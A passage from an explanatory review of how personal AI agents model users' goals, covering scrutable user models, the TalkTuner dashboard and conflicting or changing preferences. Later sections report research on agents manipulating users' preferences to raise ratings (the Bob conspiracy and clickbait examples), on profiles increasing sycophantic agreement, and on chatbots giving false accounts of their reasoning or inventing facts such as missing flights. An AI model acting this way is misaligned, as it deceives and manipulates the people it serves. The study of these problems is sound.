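Lindley and colleagues distinguish a stored goal from its status. A goal may be current or historical. Later work may have upheld or replaced it, and some team members may accept it while others oppose it. In one example, the team writes a goal file for a meeting with an engineer, and an agent uses the file to prepare a presentation. A few days after the meeting, the text is the same but the goal is historical. An agent that finds the file a month later needs this information before it prepares anything else.

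The instruction "Run on Tuesdays at six" also changed from current to historical when John got bored. Saving the date and the reason with each instruction would at least give the agent something to check. If John chose Tuesdays because his running club met then, and the club closed, the agent should ask him whether the instruction still applies.

Nobody could check every stored statement before every action, so the researchers want systems to focus on "consequential moments", when an action depends on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. For John's agent, buying him a year's membership of the running club would count, but suggesting one more run would not.

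The framework is plausible and fits John's case well, but it is a proposal based on a few examples. All three settings involve knowledge work, and one is the researchers' own, so they may have seen what their theory led them to expect. They used AI to help analyse the two team studies, then checked its suggestions against the data. They did not compare different language models, and they do not treat their interviews and records as direct measures of anyone's mental model. They have not yet applied the framework to a new team to test whether tracking the status of goals prevents mistakes.

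## Does the user need to see and correct the agent's model?

An agent can support a user well, at least for a while, with a user model that the user never sees. But a user who can't see the model will find it hard to predict the agent, notice its mistakes or object to them. Designers of teaching software have let students inspect and dispute such models since the 1990s. In a small trial with schoolchildren, discussing the model reduced disagreement more than just looking at it. Most of this research concerns models of what students know or of users' age and gender, and very little concerns models of users' goals.

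### An accurate profile that John never sees

John's agent infers from his phone that he is bored with running and starts suggesting swims without telling him why. Its user model now matches his self-model on this point, and John is pleased. But they have no mutual knowledge of the match, because John doesn't know what the agent believes about him and the agent doesn't know whether he would agree.

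A match between an agent's model and the user's goals can be useful even when the agent doesn't tell the user about it. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024) had people ask a chatbot about business travel rules, such as whether they could claim for a taxi. One version always answered at once, and another always worked through a fixed series of questions. A third judged from the wording of each request how much to ask first, without telling users it was doing so. The third version succeeded in 47 of 61 conversations, compared with 35 of 61 for the version that answered at once and 29 of 66 for the one that used fixed questions.

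This chatbot adapted to how people wanted to talk, not to their goals, which the researchers had set. Each person also had only three conversations. Someone who asks about taxis and gets an answer about hotels can also see at once that something is wrong.

Other mistakes are harder to see. If John's agent wrongly concludes from where he shops that he is short of money, it may stop mentioning the climbing wall. John gets a list of sensible activities, with no sign that one is missing. He can't turn down a suggestion he never receives, and a refusal doesn't show which part of the model was wrong. Both are problems for the argument that profiles can stay hidden because users correct the model whenever they turn down a suggestion.

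If John can see the model, the agent can also learn from his silence. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure of an entry, and John would object to a wrong entry 60 per cent of the time and never to a right one. If he reads the entry and doesn't object, the probability that it is right rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), or about 0.91. If he never sees it, the agent learns nothing from his silence. İnan and colleagues wanted agents to keep what they have inferred separate from what both sides have accepted, and John can't accept an entry he doesn't know about.

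### Tracing a belief to its source

The computer scientist Judy Kay calls for "scrutable" user models, which users can examine to see what a system has recorded about them and why. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagines Jane, who reads an electronic newspaper that selects stories to suit her. Its user model records that she likes films about Flipper, the dolphin. Jane should be able to find this entry and see what led to it. She may have given high ratings to several children's films about animals, or ordered some from an online service that passed the information on. If the films were for her nephew, she will know immediately why the entry is wrong.

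To make this possible, Kay's group developed a way of representing user models that lets the system explain which sources each belief came from and how it interpreted them. Alongside "likes running", the agent might record that John asked for Tuesday runs in March, completed nine of the first ten and has completed one of the last six. Anyone reading that would suspect the entry was out of date.

Kay argues for scrutability mainly because users should be able to feel in control. People who know that a system adapts to them wonder what others see and whether they are missing something. She also cites the 1995 European directive on data protection, which required organisations to give people their data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source. The EU has since replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation, which also gives people the right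 to access their data.

Wasinger, Wallbank and colleagues (2013), in *Scrutable User Models and Personalised Item Recommendation in Mobile Lifestyle Applications*, applied the idea to a phone app that recommends meals at a restaurant. Recommending meals is closer to a support agent's work than selecting news is, though the choice usually affects the diner for only an evening.

### Who wins a disagreement?

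Inspecting the model may show John that he and the agent disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right. Researchers on teaching software have tried several ways of settling such disagreements. Their programs keep a learner model, which is a user model of what a student knows, and an open learner model is one that the student can see. Bull (2016), in *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today’s learner models*, describes designs that differ in who has the last word:

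| Design | How a disagreement ends | What it might mean for John |
|---|---|---|
| Editable | The student changes the model directly | He deletes "loves running" |
| Persuadable | The student offers evidence and the system decides | He has to choose three swims before the agent changes the entry |
| Open to added evidence | The system combines the student's information with its other data | His statement counts alongside his record of sessions |
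| Negotiated | Student and system discuss the entry and try to agree | They discuss why he has stopped running |

Bull and Pain's Mr Collins (1995) is an early system that lets students negotiate what it records about them. It stores its estimate of how well a student understands something alongside how confident the student is. Either side can challenge the other, offer evidence, ask for an explanation or propose a compromise. If they still disagree, the system keeps both views and shows them to the student. Keeping both would suit John's agent, which could record that he says he loves swimming and that he has cancelled six swims, without deleting either.

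Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children’s Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tested whether negotiation adds anything to inspection. Twenty-five British pupils aged 10 and 11 answered questions on six science topics and rated their own confidence in each. The system scored their knowledge from 0 to 1 and updated the score after each answer:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × result

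The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α determines how quickly old answers lose their influence. If α is 0.3, a correct answer raises a score from 0.5 to 0.65. The system smoothed the children's confidence ratings in the same way.

All the children could see both sets of scores and change their own ratings. For 13 of them, a chatbot also pointed out disagreements, explained the evidence behind the system's scores and offered more questions. At first, the children disagreed with the system on an average of 3.9 of the six topics. After two sessions, this number had fallen by 3.15 among children with the chatbot and by 1.5 among the others. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, even though the children with the chatbot answered fewer questions (35 on average, against 51). The fall among children without the chatbot was significant only by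 a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it looks for a change in just one direction.

Kerly and Bull treat a smaller gap as a sign that the children had become better at assessing themselves. This assumes that the system was right, which is reasonable when it has just tested a child on evaporation. When they disagreed, the chatbot first suggested that the child change their belief to match the system's. If John's agent did this, it might cite his cancelled swims until he agreed that he disliked swimming. The user model would then match his self-model, but he might have cancelled only because the pool was crowded. So John should have the final say on what he wants, though the agent can reasonably dispute how often he swam.

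The trial was small. Thomson and Mitrovic noted in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* that developers had built very few negotiable models, and only in relatively simple systems.

Wolff and colleagues designed a dialogue that lets users correct a support agent's reasoning as well as its stored facts. The agent first explains its advice by giving the goal, the action and the context. For example, it might tell John that it suggested a run because he wants a workout and it isn't raining. John then picks the part he thinks is wrong. If the agent was certain of that part, it shows him the smallest set of stored facts that implies it, and he removes the mistake. If the part was only an assumption, the agent asks what it should have assumed instead. It then looks for what kept it from reaching John's conclusion, such as a missing rule or a preference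 that ranked another option higher, so that he can correct it.

Wolff and colleagues want to restrict what users can change, since some changes could make the agent less useful or even unsafe. John might otherwise delete the limits his physiotherapist set. They also want to distinguish permanent changes from temporary exceptions. If John refuses to run today because he has a cold, the agent should not conclude that he has given up running.

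### Displaying a chatbot's guesses

Wolff and colleagues' agent reasons from explicit facts and rules, so it can show users how it models them. Much of a language model's picture of a user is in its internal state, which people can't read directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried to display some of it. They used a version of Llama 2, an openly available model that was then a year old.

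The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users whose age, gender, education or socioeconomic status they had specified. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect these attributes from the numbers inside Llama 2 as it processed a conversation. A probe calculates

p = σ(w · x)

where x is the list of internal numbers, w is a list of weights learned in training, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. On conversations that the researchers had kept out of training, the best probes for the four attributes were right between 94 and 98 per cent of the time.

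The TalkTuner dashboard shows the most likely value for each user attribute beside the chat. Users can change these values, for example by setting gender to male. The program then shifts the chatbot's internal numbers in a direction associated with male users, and the chatbot answers again.

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its guesses about their age, gender and education matched their own reports 78 per cent of the time. Labelling everyone an adult woman with a degree would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time, because all the participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group and 11 were women.

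The dashboard was more useful for explaining strange answers. A man who kept getting dress suggestions could see that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. He didn't mind a stereotyped answer as long as it was for the right gender. He also found that when he set his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

In the researchers' tests, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A traveller without a dashboard would have little reason to doubt this, just as John has no reason to ask about the missing climbing wall.

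None of the four attributes is a goal, so seeing that the chatbot had classed him as a middle-aged man with a degree would not tell John whether it had registered that he wants variety. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) review newer methods that translate a model's internal state into ordinary language, which could let users ask about more than a fixed list of attributes. But they find that most interfaces to models' internals are for expert auditors and few are for ordinary users. Their proposal for inspecting how a model represents its user is speculative.

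Commercial memory controls are simpler because they deal only with an assistant's saved notes. In 2024, for example, OpenAI introduced a page where ChatGPT users could read and delete saved memories. This is much like an editable learner model, in which the user's changes are final. Deleting "Runs on Tuesdays at six" keeps that note out of later conversations, but the assistant can still guess the same thing again from what John writes. The guesses in its internal state don't appear in the notes. A list of notes also falls short of what Kay asked for unless it shows where each note came from.

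### What the user believes about the agent

Even if John can read every entry, he may not know how the agent will use it. He enters "swim more" as a preference, but the agent treats it as a rule and sends him to the pool when he has a cold. John knew what he wanted but specified it badly because he misunderstood the agent. *Expectation Alignment*, by Mechergui and Sreedharan, describes this kind of error.

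Such mistakes seem to be common when people write instructions for chatbots. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny (2025) asked people to design a chatbot and predict its personality, and they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the study could analyse. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran a randomised study with 246 people to test displays of a chatbot's traits based on its internal state. The displays improved participants' ability to anticipate and evaluate the chatbot's behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation, and made them less overconfident. This is evidence that ordinary people can use information about a model's internals, although the displays showed how the chatbot was behaving, not what it believed about the user.

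An agent could also tell people what it can do. *Transparent Conversational Agents* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a spoken recipe adviser. When a conversation went wrong or became inefficient, one version explained what it had understood or what else the user could do. For example, if someone added three ingredients one by one, it pointed out that they could name several at once. The other version only said that it hadn't understood and asked the user to repeat.

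The 52 participants whose results the researchers analysed each had three conversations with one version. After each conversation, they rated whether the agent had six capabilities, two of which didn't exist. Scores could range from −6 to 6:

| Average score | After the first conversation | After the third conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that explained its capabilities | 2.38 | 3.73 |
| Basic agent | 2.65 | 3.69 |

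Both groups improved significantly, but they did not differ significantly from each other. People who heard the explanations spoke in longer sentences (5.6 words on average, against 4.8), so the explanations may have changed how they talked without improving their understanding. The full sample was large enough to detect a moderate change in the same people over time, but each group was half that size, so a comparison between them would reliably detect only a large difference. The speech recogniser also caused confusion. One participant asked the agent to read a recipe aloud, which it couldn't do, and was unsure whether the agent lacked the ability or had misheard.

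Practice was enough for these users to learn something about the agent, and a bad recipe suggestion does little harm. Other mistakes are more serious. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read the files on a project's "ignore" list. If the agent can read them, he may accidentally send private data to another company.

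### Privacy, discomfort and misleading displays

A visible profile can cause privacy problems. If John's agent infers that he exercises mainly to look better than his brother, his brother could read this on John's phone. A clear label is also easier for a company to store or sell than a vague internal guess. Seven of TalkTuner's 19 users worried about privacy, and some of them mentioned targeted advertising.

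Hiding the profile does not solve this problem, because the company can still use it. One participant in Chen, Wu and colleagues' study pointed out that without the dashboard, people wouldn't know how much the chatbot had learned about them. Another said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see it and be able to change it. Overall, participants rated their wish to see the model at 6.1 out of 7, though most came from science or technology backgrounds.

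Even so, five participants said the chatbot's guesses about them were uncomfortable to see. A wrong guess can be worse, because the user may have to reveal something to correct it. One participant noted that a person with little money might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". A user should therefore be able to tell an agent not to guess about a subject, without having to supply the right answer.

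A display can also describe the user accurately without showing what drives the agent's answers. In TalkTuner, the probes that were best at detecting an attribute were not the best at changing the chatbot's answers. For gender, shifting the chatbot's internal numbers with the detection probe changed the answers as intended in 80 per cent of tests, compared with 93 per cent for a probe trained for control. Asking the chatbot to explain itself is also unreliable. Chen, Wu and colleagues cite evidence that language models give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. A better check is to change an entry and see whether the answer changes. If John switches off "wants variety" and gets the same plan, that entry probably wasn't responsible for it.

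This matters because a display can change how much people trust an agent. Ten of TalkTuner's users linked their trust to whether the chatbot's model of them was correct, and Karny found that showing users a chatbot's predicted traits increased trust. But an agent that guesses John's age correctly may still be bad at planning his exercise.

Checking a profile also takes effort, and few people would read a long one every week. Huang and colleagues report that explanations work especially well when users ask for them or when a system does something unexpected. John's agent could therefore keep the full model available and bring up an entry only when that entry makes a noticeable difference, including when it rules something out. If the agent tells him it left out the climbing wall because it thought the price would put him off, he can correct the mistake in a few words.

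## What if users are mistaken, divided or influenced about their own goals?

Users generally know more about their own goals than anyone else does, so their view of those goals is a sensible standard for judging an agent's user model. But people can be wrong about what would help them, want incompatible things, or not yet know what they want. An agent can also change a user's goals while trying to learn them, and its model may then match the user's even though it never understood the user. A practical concern is that, in recent experiments, many language models agreed with users more readily when they had a profile of them.

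### A mistaken user

Suppose John believes that running will strengthen his bad knee, although his physiotherapist says it will make the knee worse. He asks the agent to plan four runs a week. If the agent's user model also represents running as good for his knee, it matches his self-model perfectly, but the plan will injure him.

The agent can avoid this by keeping one entry for John's belief that running helps his knee and another for the physiotherapist's advice. The first entry is accurate even though the belief is false, because the agent can know John's opinion without sharing it. To measure overlap, a researcher should therefore ask both John and the agent, "What does John think running does to his knee?" If she leaves out "John thinks", a correct answer from the agent will differ from John's and lower the overlap score.

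In human teams, researchers can measure the accuracy of mental models separately from their similarity by asking an expert. For an agent's model of John, the right expert depends on the question. The physiotherapist knows better than John how running affects his knee. It is up to John to decide whether a game of football with friends is worth a sore knee, though he may misjudge how he will feel the next day.

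Mistakes about facts are easier for an agent to handle. If John gives up running once he understands the advice, his goal of a healthy knee hasn't changed, and the agent has helped him pursue it. It is harder to know what to do when the goal itself seems to serve him badly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists several reasons why people prefer things that harm them: they may not know about the harm, be addicted, give too little weight to the future, or want to hurt themselves.

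Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may accept going without more easily. If John has always been picked last for teams, he may say he only wants to walk round the block. An agent that matched his self-model would never suggest anything else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

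From the outside, though, an adapted preference looks just like contentment. John may simply enjoy walking round the block. The agent could suggest one swim and see whether he likes it, but it would be presumptuous to conclude from his modest goal that he is wrong about himself.

In her dissertation, Chen considers users who want to exercise to a dangerous extent or skip medication against medical advice. An agent could refuse, gently suggest something else or bring in a human expert. But she points out that "healthy" is not a neutral word. Many cultures treat thinness as a sign of self-control, for example, and a user may reject a weight-loss goal because they find it psychologically harmful. An agent that treats this rejection as a mistake could do harm while trying to serve the user's interests. Chen suggests that good support may sometimes mean helping users explain and defend their position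 against expert advice.

### A divided user

On Sunday, John plans a run for Tuesday evening. On Tuesday, he would rather stay on the sofa. This could be an example of hyperbolic discounting, one of the causes of harmful preferences that Gabriel mentions. People value a reward less if they have to wait for it, and the value falls fastest at the start of the wait. A common formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

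where A is the full value of the reward, D is the delay and k describes how impatient the person is. Suppose the sofa is worth 5 to John on Tuesday evening, while the benefit of the run is worth 9 but doesn't arrive until Wednesday evening. With k = 1 and the delay in days, he values them like this:

| When John decides | Sofa | Run | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday evening | 5/3, or 1.67 | 9/4, or 2.25 | Run |
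| Tuesday evening | 5/1, or 5 | 9/2, or 4.5 | Sofa |

The sofa and the run have the same full values on both days, and only the delays differ. An agent that asks about his priorities on Sunday will build a different user model from one that asks on Tuesday, and each model will match his self-model on the day the agent asked.

The agent shouldn't always follow the plan John makes on Sunday, even though he installed it to help him with evenings like Tuesday. On Sunday he doesn't have to do any running, and he may underestimate how tired he will be. If the agent always held him to the plan, it would send him out onto icy pavements when he was exhausted.

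In one of Chen's scenarios, the user comes home exhausted on a day when he is due to run. The agent offers to move the run to tomorrow, then asks whether this is a one-off or it should stop suggesting exercise when he is tired. In another, the user wants pizza, cake and beer on his birthday. The researchers then asked participants to imagine that he had severe diabetes and this food could be dangerous. His present desire and long-term goal are much the same in both versions, but giving in to the desire would be far riskier in the second.

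An agent that pushes too hard also risks being uninstalled, and then it can't help with any of the user's goals. One participant in Chen and colleagues' focus groups said they would uninstall an app that kept going after a user had told it to stop.

John could settle some of this in advance. On Sunday, he might allow the agent one reminder and one offer of a shorter run, after which it has to leave him alone. His plan would then still have some influence, but he could refuse when he's tired. This arrangement works less well if he wants to cancel it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

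Alice may have changed her mind, or she may just be hungry. A waiting period could help distinguish the two. If a change to the rule takes effect only the next day, a passing temptation will probably be gone by then, while a real change of mind should last. But she would have to agree to the waiting period beforehand, and the assistant would still be overriding an adult's choice about her own dinner that evening.

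### An undecided user

Sometimes the user has no settled goal for the agent to match. *When to Act, When to Wait* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites Subramonyam and colleagues (2023), who describe intent as maturing gradually. A person starts with a vague idea and refines it by adding details and constraints. The agent's questions can become part of this process. If it asks John whether he prefers the gym or the pool, he may pick the pool and start to think of himself as a swimmer, when a different list of options might have led him to become a climber.

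If the agent helped shape the user's answer about their goals, a close match between the user model and the self-model is weak evidence that the agent has discovered anything. One way to check is to ask again with different options in a different order. If the user's answer changes, the agent should treat it as provisional.

Qian and colleagues built a simulation called STORM to study users who are unsure of their needs. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It wrote the user's messages and private "inner thoughts" that the assistant couldn't see, and rated the user's satisfaction from 0 to 1. The researchers generated 4,800 conversations from 600 user profiles and marked 0, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the profile details as unknown. They compared assistants that had the user's profile with assistants that had only the conversation. A second language model scored how much the replies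 clarified the user's goal.

The table gives the range of average scores across the four levels of uncertainty. The clarity scores are for conversations without a profile.

| Assistant | Satisfaction with profile | Satisfaction without profile | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 4.66–5.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87–0.89 | 0.75–0.80 | 5.30–5.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 0.89–0.91 | 0.74–0.79 | 6.45–6.83 |
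| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85–0.90 | 0.67–0.76 | 7.58–7.75 |

Satisfaction was higher with the profile in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was Claude with 60 per cent of the details unknown, which scored 0.92 without the profile and 0.88 with it. Qian and colleagues suggest that missing information stopped Claude from jumping to conclusions and led it to explore more. They also report that its replies improved users' inner clarity 18 per cent more than when nothing was unknown, but their results show Claude's clarity score falling from 5.23 with nothing unknown to 4.66 with 60 per cent unknown. One exception in 16 could also easily be due to chance.

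Without a profile, Llama did the most to clarify users' goals but generally satisfied users least. A user can be happy with a reply and still be confused about what they need, so an agent that aims only for satisfaction may not help undecided users work out what they want.

However, STORM only roughly models real indecision, because deleting details from a profile doesn't make a simulated user form preferences as a person would. The paper also describes the unknown details both as things users don't know about themselves and as information the assistant lacks, which are two problems that would need different remedies.

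### Which version of John should the agent follow?

Gabriel compares several things that an AI system could match. The table applies them to John:

| Target | What the agent does | In its favour | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reminds him to run on Tuesdays at six, as he asked | John directs it himself | Like King Midas, he may get exactly what he asked for |
| Intentions | Works out what he meant and adjusts the plan | It takes account of context | He may mean to do something unwise |
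| Revealed preferences | Goes by what he does, and leaves him on the sofa | It can observe his behaviour | He may be choosing badly or expecting too little |
| Informed preferences | Does what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well | It corrects many errors | Someone has to work out what he would want, and informed people can still want harmful things |
| Interests | Does what is objectively good for him | It protects him from harm | His interests may conflict with other people's |
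| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as John or society defines this | It can combine the other targets and set limits | Someone has to choose the values |

Gabriel favours principles that combine these elements. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose the principles. Most of the difficulties he raises about values concern whole societies, but John and his agent also have to decide how much weight to give John's own account of his goals.

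The best case for deferring to John is that he has to live with the results and knows things that no sensor records, such as what his father's heart attack did to the family. If the agent could overrule him whenever it thought he was wrong, he would lose control of it when the agent was the one mistaken. Gabriel includes autonomy among the things that make a life go well, so overruling John makes his life worse in one respect even when the agent is right.

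The best argument for attending to John's interests is that people often seek help because they expect to be contradicted. Patients, for example, don't want a physiotherapist who approves every plan they bring in. Following whatever John said last also isn't neutral between his wishes, because on Tuesday evenings it always favours staying on the sofa. A company that profits from people's weaknesses could also defend itself by saying it gives them what they choose.

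These positions agree that if John has a fact wrong, the agent can correct him and then let him decide. They also agree that the agent can help him do something harmless, even if it considers it a waste of time. They conflict mainly when John understands that his choice would cause serious or irreversible harm and makes it anyway. In that case, it seems reasonable for the agent to refuse to help but not try to control what he does.

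Chen and colleagues propose a dialogue in which user and agent assess the situation together and decide how to balance present desires against long-term needs. This lets John give reasons the agent hadn't thought of. But if they talk on Tuesday evening, only the tired John takes part. The dialogue also needs a rule for what happens if he and the agent still disagree. Chen and colleagues leave open how an agent can help without becoming too paternalistic or pushy.

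Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to using preferences as the target at all. They argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values and that being rational doesn't mean satisfying as many preferences as possible. They propose that AI systems follow normative standards appropriate to their social roles, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on.

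John's agent has a role like a coach's. Its standards might require it to mention health risks, accept a refusal and never flatter him. It could follow them without deciding which of his wishes is the real one. But it would still need a good user model, because a coach can't help a client much without knowing what the client is trying to achieve. On this view, matching John's self-model helps the agent do its job but isn't the job's purpose. Negotiating the standards may be difficult, since the company that sells the agent also has a stake in them.

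### Changing the user instead of the model

In an earlier example, John weighted fitness and variety at 0.4 each and recovery at 0.2, while a mistaken agent used 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The agent can close this gap completely either by learning John's weights or by persuading him to adopt its own. To persuade him, it might praise every run and hint that variety is for people without discipline.

| | Agent learns | Agent persuades |
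|---|---|---|
| Overlap between their weights at the end | Complete | Complete |
| Activity it then suggests | Swim | Run |
| Value by John's original weights | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Value by John's weights at the end | 0.72 | 0.83 |

A satisfaction survey at the end would be even more misleading than the overlap, because it would favour the agent that persuaded him.

Carroll and colleagues developed a formal way to describe such cases. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function can change. Its central part is

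T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

which gives the probability of what comes next when the agent takes action a. Here s is the state of the world and θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person may rate the same action differently before and after. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. John's is, because his original weights favour the swim and his new ones favour the run.

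Suppose designers tell the agent to maximise the rating John gives each session at the time. If it learns, he rates each session 0.72. If it persuades him with the first run, he rates that run 0.44 and each one afterwards about 0.83. Persuasion gives the higher total from the fourth session on, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to change him.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy material at −100 and each later one at 100. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it therefore does best by converting him, even though Bob never wanted to see such material before his conversion.

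Judging everything by the person's original goals doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An agent loyal to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. They compare eight possible objectives, including these:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
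|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | They may be stuck with goals they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| One version that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it |

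All eight either risk undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

Some influence is good. Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people, and John wants the agent to change his habits. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics alone may not separate good influence from bad, since the same formal structure can describe both manipulation and welcome help.

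The means of influence may be a better guide. Chen and colleagues draw on Marijn Sax, who considers it one element of manipulation to interfere with someone's decision-making instead of dealing with them openly. Telling John that runs burn more calories than swims gives him a reason he can check and reject, whereas sending the message when he feels guiltiest relies on his guilt. Sax also warns that health apps can use the same personalisation techniques to serve their providers' interests.

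### Do user profiles make assistants more agreeable?

An agent can also make the opposite mistake of adopting the user's opinions when it should challenge them, which researchers call sycophancy. A user profile gives the agent more opinions to adopt.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations between 38 people and a chatbot, an average of 90 queries each. They then had five models give personal advice with and without information about each person. A language model judged whether the advice was overly agreeable, using a method that checks whether a reply points out any wrongdoing by the user. Some models received the greatest push from a short memory profile of the user:

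| Model | Change in agreement with a memory profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change |

Llama 4 Scout became 25 per cent more agreeable when it had the user's conversations instead of a profile. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with the conversations either, so knowing the user does not always make a model more agreeable. Agreement can also rise without any knowledge of the user, as it did with artificial conversations, by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 9 per cent for Gemini.

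In a second test, participants rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards those views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer them accurately. GPT 4.1 Mini had at least a somewhat accurate understanding of 71 per cent of participants, and Claude of 45 per cent. Whether this mirroring is a fault depends on the task. John would like his exercise plan to reflect his views, but he should be able to get an account of a medical controversy that isn't shaped by them.

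Jain and colleagues measured how agreeable the advice was, but more agreement isn't always worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By this standard, an assistant may agree that John enjoys swimming but not that running will cure his knee.

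Researchers at Meta wrote 3,298 messages designed to get an assistant to agree with imaginary users, labelled the claims as valid or invalid, and tested 14 models. Adding a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Personal conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different imaginary user. A long analytical text unrelated to any user lowered it slightly.

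Somebody else's conversation also had an effect, which suggests that some of the extra agreement comes from the personal tone of the context, not from knowledge of the user. Unrelated text produced a small decrease, so length alone doesn't explain the result. This decrease doesn't necessarily conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding about artificial conversations, because those were still conversations and the two teams measured different things.

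The Meta study used an automated grader, which matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time on one set of 299 examples and 93 per cent on another set of 99. The study's users were imaginary, and each model gave only one reply. The results therefore show that profiles can increase inappropriate agreement under pressure, but not how often this happens to a real user over several months.

Other benchmarks test related failures. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) covers cases where an outdated belief or preference in an agent's memory affects the answer to a question that doesn't mention it. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored beliefs or personal attributes bias answers towards the user when a question calls for a neutral, factual response. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes false memories. For example, if John says, "As I told you, my physiotherapist has cleared me for football," an assistant with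 no record of this should not agree that he told it.

The effect may also depend on the assistant's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models with randomly generated user descriptions and reports in its title that personalization's effect on independent judgement varies with the role. That would fit Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that an agent's role should determine how it behaves.

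### What might protect users?

Training is a possible cause. Carroll and colleagues point out that people rate an assistant's replies after reading them, so training on those ratings may reward a model for winning raters over with flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for this in three collections of human ratings. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

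They found that automated judges may be another cause. They trained a small model with judges whose scoring rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rules that de-emphasised them. Developers could therefore check whether their rules for supportive behaviour also reward an agent for keeping quiet about John's knee. They could also balance the training data to include enough cases where the user is wrong.

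An agent could also leave out parts of the profile that are irrelevant to the question, such as John's political views in a conversation about shin splints. The Meta results make this a sensible precaution, but withholding too much is also risky. STORM's simulated users were usually less satisfied when the assistant lacked their profile, and an assistant that doesn't know about John's knee can't warn him about football.

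Preventing an agent from planning far ahead would remove some of its reasons to change the user, such as the one that appeared only at John's fourth session, but not all of them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait earns an immediate reward but later makes people lose faith in the system. An agent that considers only the next click has no reason to avoid it.

They also propose a rule that permits some influence. The agent may follow a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the agent do nothing:

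EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total value under the reward function for θ. Among the policies that pass, the agent looks for one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing, so the rule protects him but makes the system useless.

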